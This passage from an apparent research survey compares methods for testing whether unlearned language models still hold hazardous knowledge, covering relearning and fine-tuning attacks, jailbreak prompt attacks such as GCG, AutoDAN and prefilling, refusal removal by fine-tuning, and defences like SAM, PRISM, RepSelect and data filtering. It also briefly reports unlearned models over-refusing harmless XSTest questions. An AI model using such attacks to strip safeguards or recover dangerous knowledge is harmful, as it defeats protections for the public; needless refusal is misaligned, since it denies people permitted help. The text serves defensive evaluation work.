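- The number of settings and random seeds tried, and whether the reported score is the best or the average.
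- The model's general ability after the attack, measured on the same run that gave the reported score.
- The result of the same attack on a control model that never had the knowledge.

The control matters most for long attacks on forget text, which can teach a model the answers. After the ten passes described above, the control's own extraction strength rose from 0.060 to 0.365. The part of a gain that suggests retained knowledge is therefore roughly

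gain of the unlearned model − gain of the control.

Subtracting the control's gain of 0.305 from FRP's gain of 0.690 leaves 0.385, so new learning could account for about 44% of FRP's gain. After one pass, the control gained only 0.008, so the correction hardly matters.

A control is easy to make for fictitious authors, but one for biology is expensive because someone has to train a model from scratch without the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models this way on filtered data, and they could serve as approximate controls. Che and colleagues list the data and steps for their fine-tuning attacks, but they compare the 65 models with the original, which always had the knowledge. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in every version of the model, so the useful comparison is with the undefended model under the same attack, as Zloczower and colleagues recommend.

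Results from different papers are hard to combine when these details vary. *Deep Ignorance* could compare the size of earlier fine-tuning attacks only roughly, because they used different models, data, batch sizes and text lengths. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other researchers' tests support only several hundred.

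*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* attacks models by training them on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, or about 65 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. It tests no other budget and claims only to rank models at this one. That limit is reasonable, though the table of learning rates above shows that a ranking can reverse when the rate doubles.

Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not guarantee that the safe will last an hour. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee of this kind for unlearning. It covers every fine-tuning attack whose steps are small enough and few enough, whether the attacker trains all the weights or only LoRA weights. The guarantee can be used to compare larger and smaller budgets, but not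 to predict whether full or LoRA fine-tuning will recover more from a given model.

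## Defences against relearning tested with other attacks

Researchers have made several unlearning methods harder to reverse by relearning, then tested them with other attacks. Like Qi and colleagues' retraining experiment on refusals, these tests help show whether different attacks rely on the same flaw.

### Training against small weight changes

Relearning works by changing the weights slightly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore trained models to stay unlearned after the worst small change. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique originally meant to help models perform well on new data. Let ℓ_f be the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and ℓ_r the retain loss, which is low when it still performs well on other text. The objective is to choose weights *θ* that minimise

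max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ* of ℓ_f(*θ* + *δ*) + *λ*ℓ_r(*θ*),

where *δ* is a change to the weights, *ρ* limits its size and *λ* sets the importance of the retain loss. The maximum stands for an attacker who makes the most damaging change within the limit.

Finding that change exactly would take too long. At each training step, SAM instead moves the weights a distance *ρ* in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This is roughly the same as minimising

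ℓ_f(*θ*) + *ρ*‖∇ℓ_f(*θ*)‖,

which penalises a steep forget loss. Where the loss is flat, a small change to the weights makes little difference, so an attacker has to change them more.

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent for versions of Zephyr-7B, averaged over five random choices of relearning examples. The examples come from the forget set, and the attacker makes one pass through them except where the table lists three.

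| Method | Before attack | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| GradDiff | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

SAM cut the gain from relearning on NPO from 17 points to 4 with 20 examples, but only from 37 to 29 with 60. It therefore seems to have made the knowledge harder to recover, so that a stronger attack was needed, without removing it. General ability fell slightly, with NPO scoring 42% on MMLU with SAM and 44% without. SAM helped RMU much less. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, while relearning can change all of them.

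They then attacked the NPO models with enhanced GCG, the prompt search that Łucki and colleagues had used. Plain NPO lost much of its unlearning. The SAM version lost none, and its accuracy stayed at about 26%. A version that averages the forget loss over random weight changes, instead of using the worst one, also fully withstood the prompts, but it was less resistant to relearning. Its accuracy reached 35% after 20 examples.

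### The first tokens of a response

To explain the result, Fan and colleagues compared each unlearned model with the original, token by token, as it responded to an adversarial prompt. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and increases as those probabilities differ more.

With plain NPO, the unlearned model diverged little from the original over the first few tokens of its response, whereas with smoothing it diverged from the start. The plain NPO result resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found. The difference between the two methods could explain why smoothing, a defence against weight changes, also stops some prompt attacks.

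But high divergence does not show that a model has lost knowledge, because a model that writes nonsense also diverges from the original. If smoothing mainly changes the first few tokens, it should help little against prefilling, where the attacker supplies those tokens. Results from another group fit that prediction.

### Smoothing weights and activations

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) introduces PRISM, a method that applies smoothing to weights to resist relearning and to activations to resist jailbreaks.

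PRISM starts by training a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless text by the activations at one layer. The classifier also sees disturbed activations,

*z*′ = *z* + *ε* sign(*g*),

where *z* is the original activation, *g* is the gradient of the classifier's error and *ε* sets the size of the disturbance. This teaches the classifier to recognise harmful text even when an attack has shifted its activations. PRISM then freezes the classifier and trains the language model until forget-set text looks harmless to it, using SAM to smooth the weights at the same time. It also removes the part of each forget update that lies along the retain gradient, so that unlearning does less damage to other abilities.

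Yan and colleagues tested relearning on a model meant to forget the Harry Potter books. Verbatim recall measures how well the model reproduces passages from the books, and book knowledge measures how well it answers questions about them. The table gives both scores after 100 steps of relearning, and lower scores are better. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the original model scored 99.6 on verbatim recall and 58.3 on book knowledge.

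| Method | Verbatim recall | Book knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| PRISM without activation smoothing | 11.1 | 41.0 |
| PRISM without weight smoothing | 16.7 | 32.3 |
| NPO with SAM | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 34.1 |

Neither kind of smoothing alone kept verbatim recall as low as PRISM did. Removing weight smoothing did more harm than removing the other kind, as expected if weight smoothing protects against relearning. On book knowledge, where lower scores are better, PRISM scored only about a point below plain NPO. In another test with fewer relearning examples, PRISM did worse than NPO with SAM, at 37.5 against 33.6. An evaluator who measured only verbatim recall would have concluded that PRISM was far more robust than NPO, although relearning restored nearly as much book knowledge with PRISM as with NPO.

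The researchers tested prompt attacks on versions of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. DOOR combines unlearning with training the model to refuse.

| Method | Prefilling, 15 tokens | Prefilling, 20 tokens | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.2 | 38.6 | 17.8 | 24.2 |
| NPO | 31.9 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
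| NPO with SAM | 32.5 | 30.7 | 0.6 | 24.1 |
| PRISM | 29.3 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| DOOR | 35.7 | 35.0 | 23.6 | 18.8 |

Adding SAM to NPO did not reduce the success of any of these attacks. PRISM did slightly better than NPO against prefilling, but it could not improve on NPO against AutoDAN, which already failed completely. DOOR was best against multi-turn attacks and worst against AutoDAN. The test of PRISM's separate parts covered only relearning, so it is unclear which part helped against prompt-based attacks.

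Some of the resistance may come from refusing too much. Yan and colleagues use XSTest to detect excessive refusals. The original model refused 88% of its questions, and the models trained with PRISM and both versions of NPO refused all of them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can suppress harmless content close to the target.

### Where unlearning and fine-tuning change the weights

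SAM also showed no benefit against relearning in a later test. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology and measured the average probability that the models gave to each token of the correct answers. After retraining, it was 15.6% for NPO with SAM, 14.8% for plain NPO and 16.8% for a model that had never undergone unlearning. The test let unlearning change the models' predictions on Wikipedia text only very slightly, so neither version of NPO had unlearned much before the retraining.

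Sondej and colleagues argue that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size. When a model trains on a passage, the change to a weight matrix has the form

Δ*W* = Σ *g*ₜ ⊗ *a*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is the activation that enters the matrix at token *t*, *g*ₜ is the gradient at its output and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The activations vary far more along some directions than others. On hazardous biology text, the strongest directions correspond to broad content, such as "virus", "RNA" and even "the", while weak ones respond to details such as a particular virus strain. Harmless text also uses the strong directions. Changing them therefore damages other abilities, and further training on related text easily changes them back.

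To test this, the researchers took the part of each weight change that lay within the few hundred strongest directions in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how much of it fell along the top 50. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack and ranged from 33% to 41% across the attack and earlier unlearning methods. For their own method, RepSelect, it was about 6%. On Qwen3.5-9B, the share was 50–62% for the attack and earlier methods and about 4% for RepSelect. RepSelect is designed to avoid these directions, so its low share shows only that it does so, and evidence of robustness has to come from attacks.

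RepSelect works as follows.

1. Train a temporary set of LoRA weights on the forget set, so that the model fully displays the behaviour to remove.
2. Go through the forget set once and add up the gradients that would raise the model's error, without applying them.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions of the total gradient in each matrix, and shrink the update along them.
4. Apply the remaining update in a single step and discard the temporary weights.

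In the third step, the method multiplies the part of the update along direction *i* by

*λ*_min ÷ *λ*ᵢ,

where *λ*ᵢ is the direction's strength and *λ*_min is that of the weakest of the 512. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest one keeps 5% of its update. The method does this for both the inputs and the outputs of each matrix.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, provide separate evidence for the same mechanism. They found that relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the strongest directions and much less along weak ones. In their simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction is approximately

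1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*),

where *σ*² is the variance of the activations along that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of the change along a strong direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 2.3%. An attack ten times as long would reverse about 21% there, so on this formula alone weak directions slow an attacker down without stopping recovery altogether. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even a very long attack could not reliably restore these directions, because the updates along them tend to cancel out.

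They tested the idea with Deeb and Roger's method, retraining the model on four fifths of the facts and testing it on the rest. On cybersecurity questions, relearning brought one unlearned model's accuracy to 55.8%, close to the original model's 57.6%. Redirecting the unlearning loss to weak directions lowered accuracy after relearning only to 52.0%. An earlier filter by Sondej and Yang, which removes strong directions from the gradient, had a larger effect, lowering it to 37.2%. Both changes together lowered it to 31.6%.

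### RepSelect under other attacks

In all 15 combinations of five datasets and three models, RepSelect lowered the answer probability after relearning by at least four times as much as the best earlier method. Sondej and colleagues also tried several other attacks on the biology version of Llama-3.1-8B. One was quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits and can thereby erase the small changes that unlearning made. The table gives the answer probability in percent.

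| Attack on the RepSelect model | Answer probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 3.8 |
| 4-bit quantization | 1.9 |
| 8-bit quantization | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless biology text | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning that avoids the 512 strongest directions | 2.7 |

None of the added attacks recovered more than fine-tuning on related facts did, on this model or the others in the comparison. Fine-tuning therefore gave an upper bound on what the other attacks recovered. Che and colleagues observed a similar bound, but the attacks it covers here are mostly other changes to the weights.

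Fine-tuning recovered about 13% of the answer probability that RepSelect had suppressed and 48% of what NPO had suppressed. The gains alone would make RepSelect look weaker, since its model gained 1.8 percentage points and the NPO model only 1.1. But NPO had lowered the probability only from 16.0% to 13.7%, so there was little to recover, and fine-tuning brought it back up to 14.8%.

The last attack in the table is adaptive, meaning the attacker knows how the defence works and looks for a way around it. The researchers tried it at three learning rates. They also tried an attack that shrinks its own updates in the same way as RepSelect, so it works mainly along the directions that RepSelect changed. This attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning in all four combinations of model and dataset tested. These results are encouraging, but the developers of a defence are not always the best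 people to defeat it, and the researchers invite others to design stronger attacks.

Results from prompt attacks are less consistent. In the few-shot test, each prompt began with five hazardous questions that were not in the test, along with their answers. The table compares the scores with those from a fine-tuning test, in which the researchers measured the percentage of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's written response. Lower scores are better in both tests. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate an altered version of its own predictions.

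| Method | Before few-shot attack | After few-shot attack | Word overlap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSelect | 0.0 | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| SimNPO | 8.4 | 14.8 | 28.5 |
| RMU | 20.5 | 29.4 | 27.9 |
| GradDiff | 32.0 | 39.4 | 27.3 |
| UNDIAL | 13.2 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| NPO | 13.9 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| No unlearning | 49.5 | 51.7 | 28.3 |

RepSelect is the best method in both tests, but the five earlier methods rank in exactly the opposite order in one test as in the other. NPO was the most resistant of the five to fine-tuning, yet five examples in the prompt brought its score almost back to the original model's. If the two orders were unrelated, a complete reversal would happen by chance one time in 120. However, the five methods' fine-tuning scores are close together and come from only 95 questions.

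A larger problem with the comparison is that Sondej and colleagues tuned each method separately for the two tests, choosing the settings that gave the lowest score after each attack. The models given few-shot prompts were therefore not the ones that were fine-tuned. The results show that RepSelect can produce a model that resists either attack, but not that one model resists both. The separate tuning may also have caused the reversal among the earlier methods. Running the few-shot prompts on the models tuned to resist fine-tuning would answer both questions.

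RepSelect was less successful at removing a tendency than at removing knowledge. It lowered Llama's answer probability on responses that encourage cruelty to animals from 15.6% to 12.8%, but fine-tuning on similar responses raised that probability to 17.8%. As with toxic text, this fine-tuning attack probably taught the model some of the behaviour.

### Models that never learned the material

All these defences try to suppress or remove what the model has already learned. *Deep Ignorance* instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. The stricter of its two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. The looser one used a classifier to restore some of those documents in the last stage of training. Neither filter noticeably reduced the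 models' general ability.

The fine-tuning attack ran for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers from the WMDP forget set. O'Brien, the paper's first author, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models improved but stayed well below the model trained on unfiltered data. Some of that improvement is probably new learning. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text for a similar number of steps left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

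The comparison with circuit breaking, which works like representation rerouting, shows how much the choice of attack matters. The researchers trained the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, both with and without adversarial disturbances.

| Attack | More resistant defence |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Filtering |
| Benign fine-tuning | Filtering |
| Optimised prompt (GCG) | Filtering, on average |
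| Sixteen worked examples in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Activation attack, multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking with adversarial training |
| Activation attack, each answer scored separately | Filtering |

Circuit breaking failed quickly under benign fine-tuning but resisted worked examples better than filtering did. An evaluator who used fine-tuning to choose between the two would have picked filtering. That is the right choice for a model with public weights, but not necessarily for one whose users can only type prompts. A model with both defences resisted worked examples and activation attacks better than a model with either one alone.

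The two rows on activation attacks also show how an attack can raise a model's score without uncovering hidden knowledge. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed when the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that it taught the models a general way of picking answers. That is plausible, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. The researchers had already left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but that may not have removed every shortcut.

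### Recovering knowledge and supplying it

Filtering did not protect the models when the prompt contained the information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that included it.

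An attack of this kind supplies knowledge, whereas the attacks in most of the earlier experiments try to recover it. A rise in score can combine several effects:

attack gain = knowledge recovered + knowledge supplied + better test-taking.

Only the first part is evidence that unlearning left something in the weights. The Hindi filler text that worked on ELM contained no biology, whereas a prompt that contains the answer may involve no recovery at all. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between these cases, depending on the text and the number of steps. Sondej and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues limited what fine-tuning could supply by testing on facts that the attack did not include.

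The distinction between recovering knowledge and supplying it limits what one attack can predict about another. The filtered models withstood long fine-tuning because they had little knowledge to recover, but this did not protect them against a prompt that contained the answer. Likewise, the upper bound from fine-tuning can hold for prompts that try to draw out what a model already knows, but fail once the user or a search tool adds new information.

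Attacks that supply knowledge to the model may matter less in practice, because the attacker has to obtain that knowledge first. As *Deep Ignorance* points out, a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model. Good training data is also expensive. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Still, a model could help someone understand or combine documents they had found, and questions that can be answered from a single abstract do not measure this.

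It is easier to give a model a harmful tendency than facts it lacks. The researchers also tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed. These models were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data, and worked examples in the prompt could make them misbehave. The researchers suggest that a model needs precise facts to answer questions about virology, but not to write toxic text or try to comply with a harmful request.

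## Using one attack in place of a full suite

No single attack in these experiments could replace all the others, but running them all on every model takes a lot of compute. An evaluator who wants to run fewer needs to know how much compute that saves and what the smaller set is likely to miss.

### What each attack costs

Che and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes that each attack needed on one model.

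| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Embedding attack | 600 | 600 |
| Latent attack | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Each fine-tuning attack | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 |

By this count, the shortest GCG search takes 320 times as many forward passes as a 16-step fine-tuning run. The real difference is smaller, because a fine-tuning step counts as one pass but processes a whole batch of passages, and some of the listed settings run for 25 or 50 steps. The settings process between 64 and about 400 passages in total. Each passage needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 190 to 1,200 forward passes. The GCG figures seem to count every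 candidate string separately, since they equal 512 candidates in each of 10 to 50 rounds. Fine-tuning therefore still takes much less compute than GCG, but not always less than BEAST or pruning. The comparison is rough because the attacks use texts of different lengths.

The evaluator must then score the attacked model on about 1,300 questions, using one forward pass for each. For pruning, the handwritten prompt and the shortest fine-tuning runs, scoring takes more compute than the attack. Leaving out these attacks saves little compute, whereas GCG and AutoPrompt account for 66–91% of all the forward passes in the table.

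Searching for good attack settings can take far more compute than a single run. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each of eight fine-tuning attacks and one setting for the embedding attack, for a total of 321 runs per model and 6,741 across all 21 models. Using only one fine-tuning attack would have reduced the total to 840 runs.

The best single attack to keep would have been a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request comes with a particular framing. It produced the highest StrongREJECT score on 14 of the 21 models. On the other seven, an evaluator who used only this attack would have missed the highest score, though perhaps not by much, since its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. But the researchers could tell it was the best only after running all nine attacks.

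The paper itself used fewer attacks on larger models. It tried 30 settings of harmful LoRA fine-tuning on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, and added jailbreak-tuning only on Qwen3-32B. The two attacks scored 0.86 and 0.88 on that model, so either one alone would have led to the same conclusion.

### Predicting the worst prompt attack

Che and colleagues tested how well a few attacks can forecast the largest gain from any prompt attack. They added the UK institute's secret attack to the original five, so the worst case is the highest of six gains. A linear regression estimates it as

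worst prompt gain ≈ *b*₀ + *b*₁*g*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*g*ₖ,

where *g*₁ to *g*ₖ are the model's gains under the *k* attacks that the evaluator has run. The researchers fitted the regression to models from all but one unlearning method, tested it on the method they had left out, and repeated this for each method. An evaluator faces the same situation when a developer submits a model trained in an unfamiliar way.

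They measured accuracy with a modified R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(*s* − *ŝ*)² ÷ Σ(*s* − μ)²,

where *s* is a test model's true worst-case gain, *ŝ* is the forecast and μ is the average gain among the models used for fitting. A score of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than always guessing that average. The usual formula uses the average of the test models instead, which an evaluator would not know in advance.

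In the main comparison, the researchers also held out each prompt attack in turn, so that it counted towards the worst case but could not serve as a predictor. With four predictors, the best set of prompt attacks scored 0.77, and the best set that could also include tampering attacks scored 0.83. The main text gives these figures as *r*, while the appendix describes the same comparison in terms of R². Allowing tampering attacks lowers the typical forecast error by about 13% if the figures are *r* and 14% if they are R².

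Even this modest gain may come partly from having more sets to choose from. With one prompt attack held out, the other five form only 5 sets of four. Adding the six tampering attacks makes 330 sets, including the original 5, so the best set cannot score lower and will probably score higher by luck. Choosing the set using results from some unlearning methods and scoring it on others would remove this advantage.

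Che and colleagues think the experiment understates what tampering attacks can add to the predictions, partly because GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest prompt attacks, correlate at 0.88. When one is held out, the other remains among the predictors as a close substitute, which a truly new prompt attack may not have.

They also ranked every set of three attacks by typical error. The five best were:

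| Predictors | Typical error (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, PAIR, embedding attack | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Handwritten prompt, AutoPrompt, LoRA | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| BEAST, AutoPrompt, LoRA | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| GCG, PAIR, benign fine-tuning | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| Handwritten prompt, embedding attack, LoRA | 4.7 | 0.69 |

The paper gives the errors as percentages, such as 0.045%, but 0.045% of this test is less than one question, so the figures must be fractions.

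All five sets combine prompt and tampering attacks, which the researchers take as support for testing a model in varied ways. The support is weak, because 180 of the 220 possible sets of three from the twelve attacks also combine both types. A random ranking would put five such sets at the top about 36% of the time.

LoRA appears in three of the five sets, even though adversarial fine-tuning has no clear correlation with prompt attacks on its own. A small prompt gain could mean that a model resists prompts or that it has little lost knowledge to recover. The LoRA gain may help the regression separate these cases because it mostly reflects how much biology a model has lost.

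The best checkpoints of the eight methods gained an average of 4.5 points under the strongest of the original prompt attacks, which is about the size of the typical forecast error. A forecast with this much error could flag a model whose score a prompt might raise by 20 points, but it could not reliably distinguish a model that would gain 2 points from one that would gain 7.

### Why the average case is different

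When Che and colleagues predicted the success of each prompt attack separately and averaged the results, adding tampering attacks as predictors did not consistently improve the predictions. Different prompt attacks give closely matching results on these models, so results from one or two already predict those of another typical prompt attack well.

The worst case depends on whichever attack does unusually well. Suppose five prompt attacks each raise a model's score by 5 points, and a sixth raises it by 25. The sixth attack increases the average gain from 5 points to only 8.3, but it increases the maximum from 5 to 25. The results of the first five attacks would not predict this. The result of a tampering attack might, if it exposes the same weakness in another way.

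The researchers give a similar explanation, which is that tampering attacks work through different mechanisms and so add information about extreme cases. The regressions are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. It would help to know whether the five models on which the institute's attack outperformed fine-tuning also had unusually high gains under pruning or benign fine-tuning.

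### Prediction from similar models

An evaluator can also save work by using results from models that have already faced a full suite. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts how often jailbreaks will succeed on a new model based on how closely its responses resemble those of other models.

They send the same *m* prompts to every model and convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between models *i* and *j* is

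*D*ᵢⱼ = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ ÷ √*m*,

where μᵢ contains the average numbers for model *i*'s responses to each prompt. They then place the models on an eight-dimensional map that roughly preserves these distances, and estimate the new model's success rate from its position relative to models with known rates. Their combined method averages this estimate with the success rate on the *m* prompts themselves, and learns how much weight to give each.

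The test used 79 models and 2,622 prompts. In each of 200 random splits, 50 models served as references and the other 29 as new models. One task was to identify the most susceptible quarter. The researchers scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the susceptible models with few false alarms. A random ranking would score about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50 prompts, less than 2% of the full set.

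Resemblance helps most when there are very few prompts. With 5 prompts, the combined method's average error was 5.2 percentage points lower than the error from measuring the success rate on those prompts alone. The advantage fell to 2.4 points with 10 prompts and 0.3 with 50, so an evaluator who can run 50 prompts gains little from the map.

Harmless prompts were about as useful for placing models on the map as a typical category of harmful prompts, so an evaluator could screen a model without asking it for anything dangerous. The method also worked on 100 versions of one small Google model that differed only in their system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives), scoring 0.86 with 50 prompts.

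These figures concern a model's average success rate over one collection of prompts. They do not show that resemblance can predict the best prompt attack or the result of fine-tuning. For unlearned models, the map would also have to capture what unlearning changed, and an evaluator would first need many such models with known results.

### Fine-tuning as a worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to estimate the worst case before publishing the weights. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Earlier practice was often weaker. Che and colleagues note that Meta reported no tampering attacks in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and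 Llama 3.

OpenAI's attack used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the responses the trainer wants. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and reduced refusals to nearly 0%. Further training made the model better at biology with a web browser, or at hacking exercises. The released model scored 0 on a set of long questions about biological threats because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Testing only the released model would not have shown that fine-tuning could produce this score.

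The fine-tuned model did one point better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after this fine-tuning.

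This test was broader than a single fine-tuning run. In cybersecurity, the team also trained on successful solutions, sampled several possible actions at each step, and allowed repeated attempts. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so the attack could teach the model new knowledge as well as recover what it already had. The test therefore suits a decision about releasing weights, where the concern is what an attacker could build, but it would not show whether unlearning had removed anything.

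For the closed model o3, Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. This assumes that a jailbreak can remove refusals but cannot make a model more capable.

An outside review shows how much such a test depends on its settings. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made 17 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. In response to one, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill in which its models remained furthest below experts. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and published its review under a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI's approval. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in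 biology in advance, but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the fine-tuned model came to them.

### Unlearning toolkits still run several attacks

Researchers who build general tools for testing unlearning have not settled on one attack. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides three kinds of stress test for text models: relearning, quantization and probes.

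Their results show why one of these interventions cannot replace another. They tested whether a measure of forgetting stays reliable after each intervention, scoring reliability on a scale where 1 is best. A common measure based on word overlap with the correct answer scored 0.93 under quantization but only 0.48 under relearning. Many models that had seemed to forget regained the material faster than a model that had never learned it, and an evaluator who tried only quantization would have seen little sign of this.

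*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) runs a longer list of attacks on models that process both images and text. It groups the attacks into those on the model (relearning, quantization and probes), those on the input (such as jailbreaks and altered images) and membership inference, which tries to work out whether particular material was in the training data.

Across the ten unlearning methods compared, robustness to the first group of attacks correlates with robustness to the second at 0.87, calculated from the published scores. Without the two methods that badly damaged general ability, the correlation falls to 0.67. One of those two, gradient ascent, had the highest scores in both groups but reduced general ability from 0.421 to 0.066. Robustness to membership inference correlates at −0.47 with robustness to attacks on the model. Strongly suppressing material may make it stand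 out, which would help someone trying to identify it.

These correlations warrant caution because the scores do not measure gains from unlearning. The model without unlearning scored 0.835 against attacks on the model, slightly higher than three of the unlearning methods.

Limited computing power still leads researchers to favour one attack. Sondej and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the strongest known attack on unlearning and ran it on all 15 combinations of model and dataset. They ran few-shot prompts and their adaptive attack on only two models and two datasets. That choice is reasonable for testing a defence against people who have the weights, but it leaves less evidence about how well the defence resists prompts.

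### Rejecting a claim of removal

One successful attack is enough to reject a developer's claim that a model no longer contains some knowledge, as long as the attack did not supply the knowledge itself. An evaluator can start with the attacks that take the least effort and stop at the first success. For six of the eight methods in the study of 65 models, a single fine-tuning step would have been enough to reject such a claim.

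A control model, or a test on facts the attack did not include, helps rule out new learning. Attacks that supply very little information, such as benign fine-tuning and direction removal, give the clearest results.

One failed attack does not confirm that the knowledge was removed. The evaluator should check that the attack works on a model with recoverable knowledge, then try other attacks.

### Ranking two methods

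One attack is usually not enough to choose between two unlearning methods, because the result can depend on the kind of attack, the training data or even the learning rate.

One prompt attack can be a rough substitute for another on models that share a base. If gains follow a bivariate normal distribution, the usual bell-shaped pattern for two related measurements, the chance that two attacks put a random pair of models in the same order is

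½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π,

where *r* is the correlation between the attacks and the angle is in radians. The correlations among prompt attacks on the 65 models range from 0.78 to 0.97, which gives 78% to 92%. Even the best proxy would reverse about one pair in 13. For the jailbreaks that *SoK* compared across different models, the median correlation of 0.55 gives 69%, so nearly a third of pairs would be reversed. Two models with similar results are more likely than average to change places.

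Testing with one attack is accurate enough to discard clearly poor unlearning methods before a fuller test. For the final choice, an evaluator should run the strongest available attack of each kind that the model's users could carry out. If one method does better under all of them, the evaluator can choose it. If not, the evaluator has to decide which attacks matter most for that release.

### Certifying a closed model against prompts

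A single fine-tuning attack can support a claim that prompts will not recover much only if it recovers little from a model that still works well. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded the best of the original prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, but no method's best checkpoint both worked well and kept fine-tuning from recovering much.

RepSelect comes closer. Sondej and colleagues report MMLU scores within 1–2% of the original models', and fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct biology answers only from about 2% to between 3% and 4%. An evaluator should still test some prompts directly, because the institute's secret attack and Cascade both outperformed fine-tuning on some models.

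When fine-tuning recovers much of the knowledge, that result alone cannot establish whether other attacks would succeed. The evaluator then needs a varied set of prompt attacks, with pruning and benign fine-tuning as extra low-compute checks, since these two best tracked the institute's attack. If none of these attacks recovers the knowledge, the evaluator can conclude only that the attacks tested failed.

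For a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, testing a helpful-only version, which answers every request, may be better than any search for jailbreaks. If the helpful-only version cannot give dangerous help even with the tools and documents a real attacker could use, removing the ordinary model's refusals should not make that model dangerous either. If it can, safety depends on whether the ordinary model's refusals withstand attacks, and testing one attack cannot establish that.
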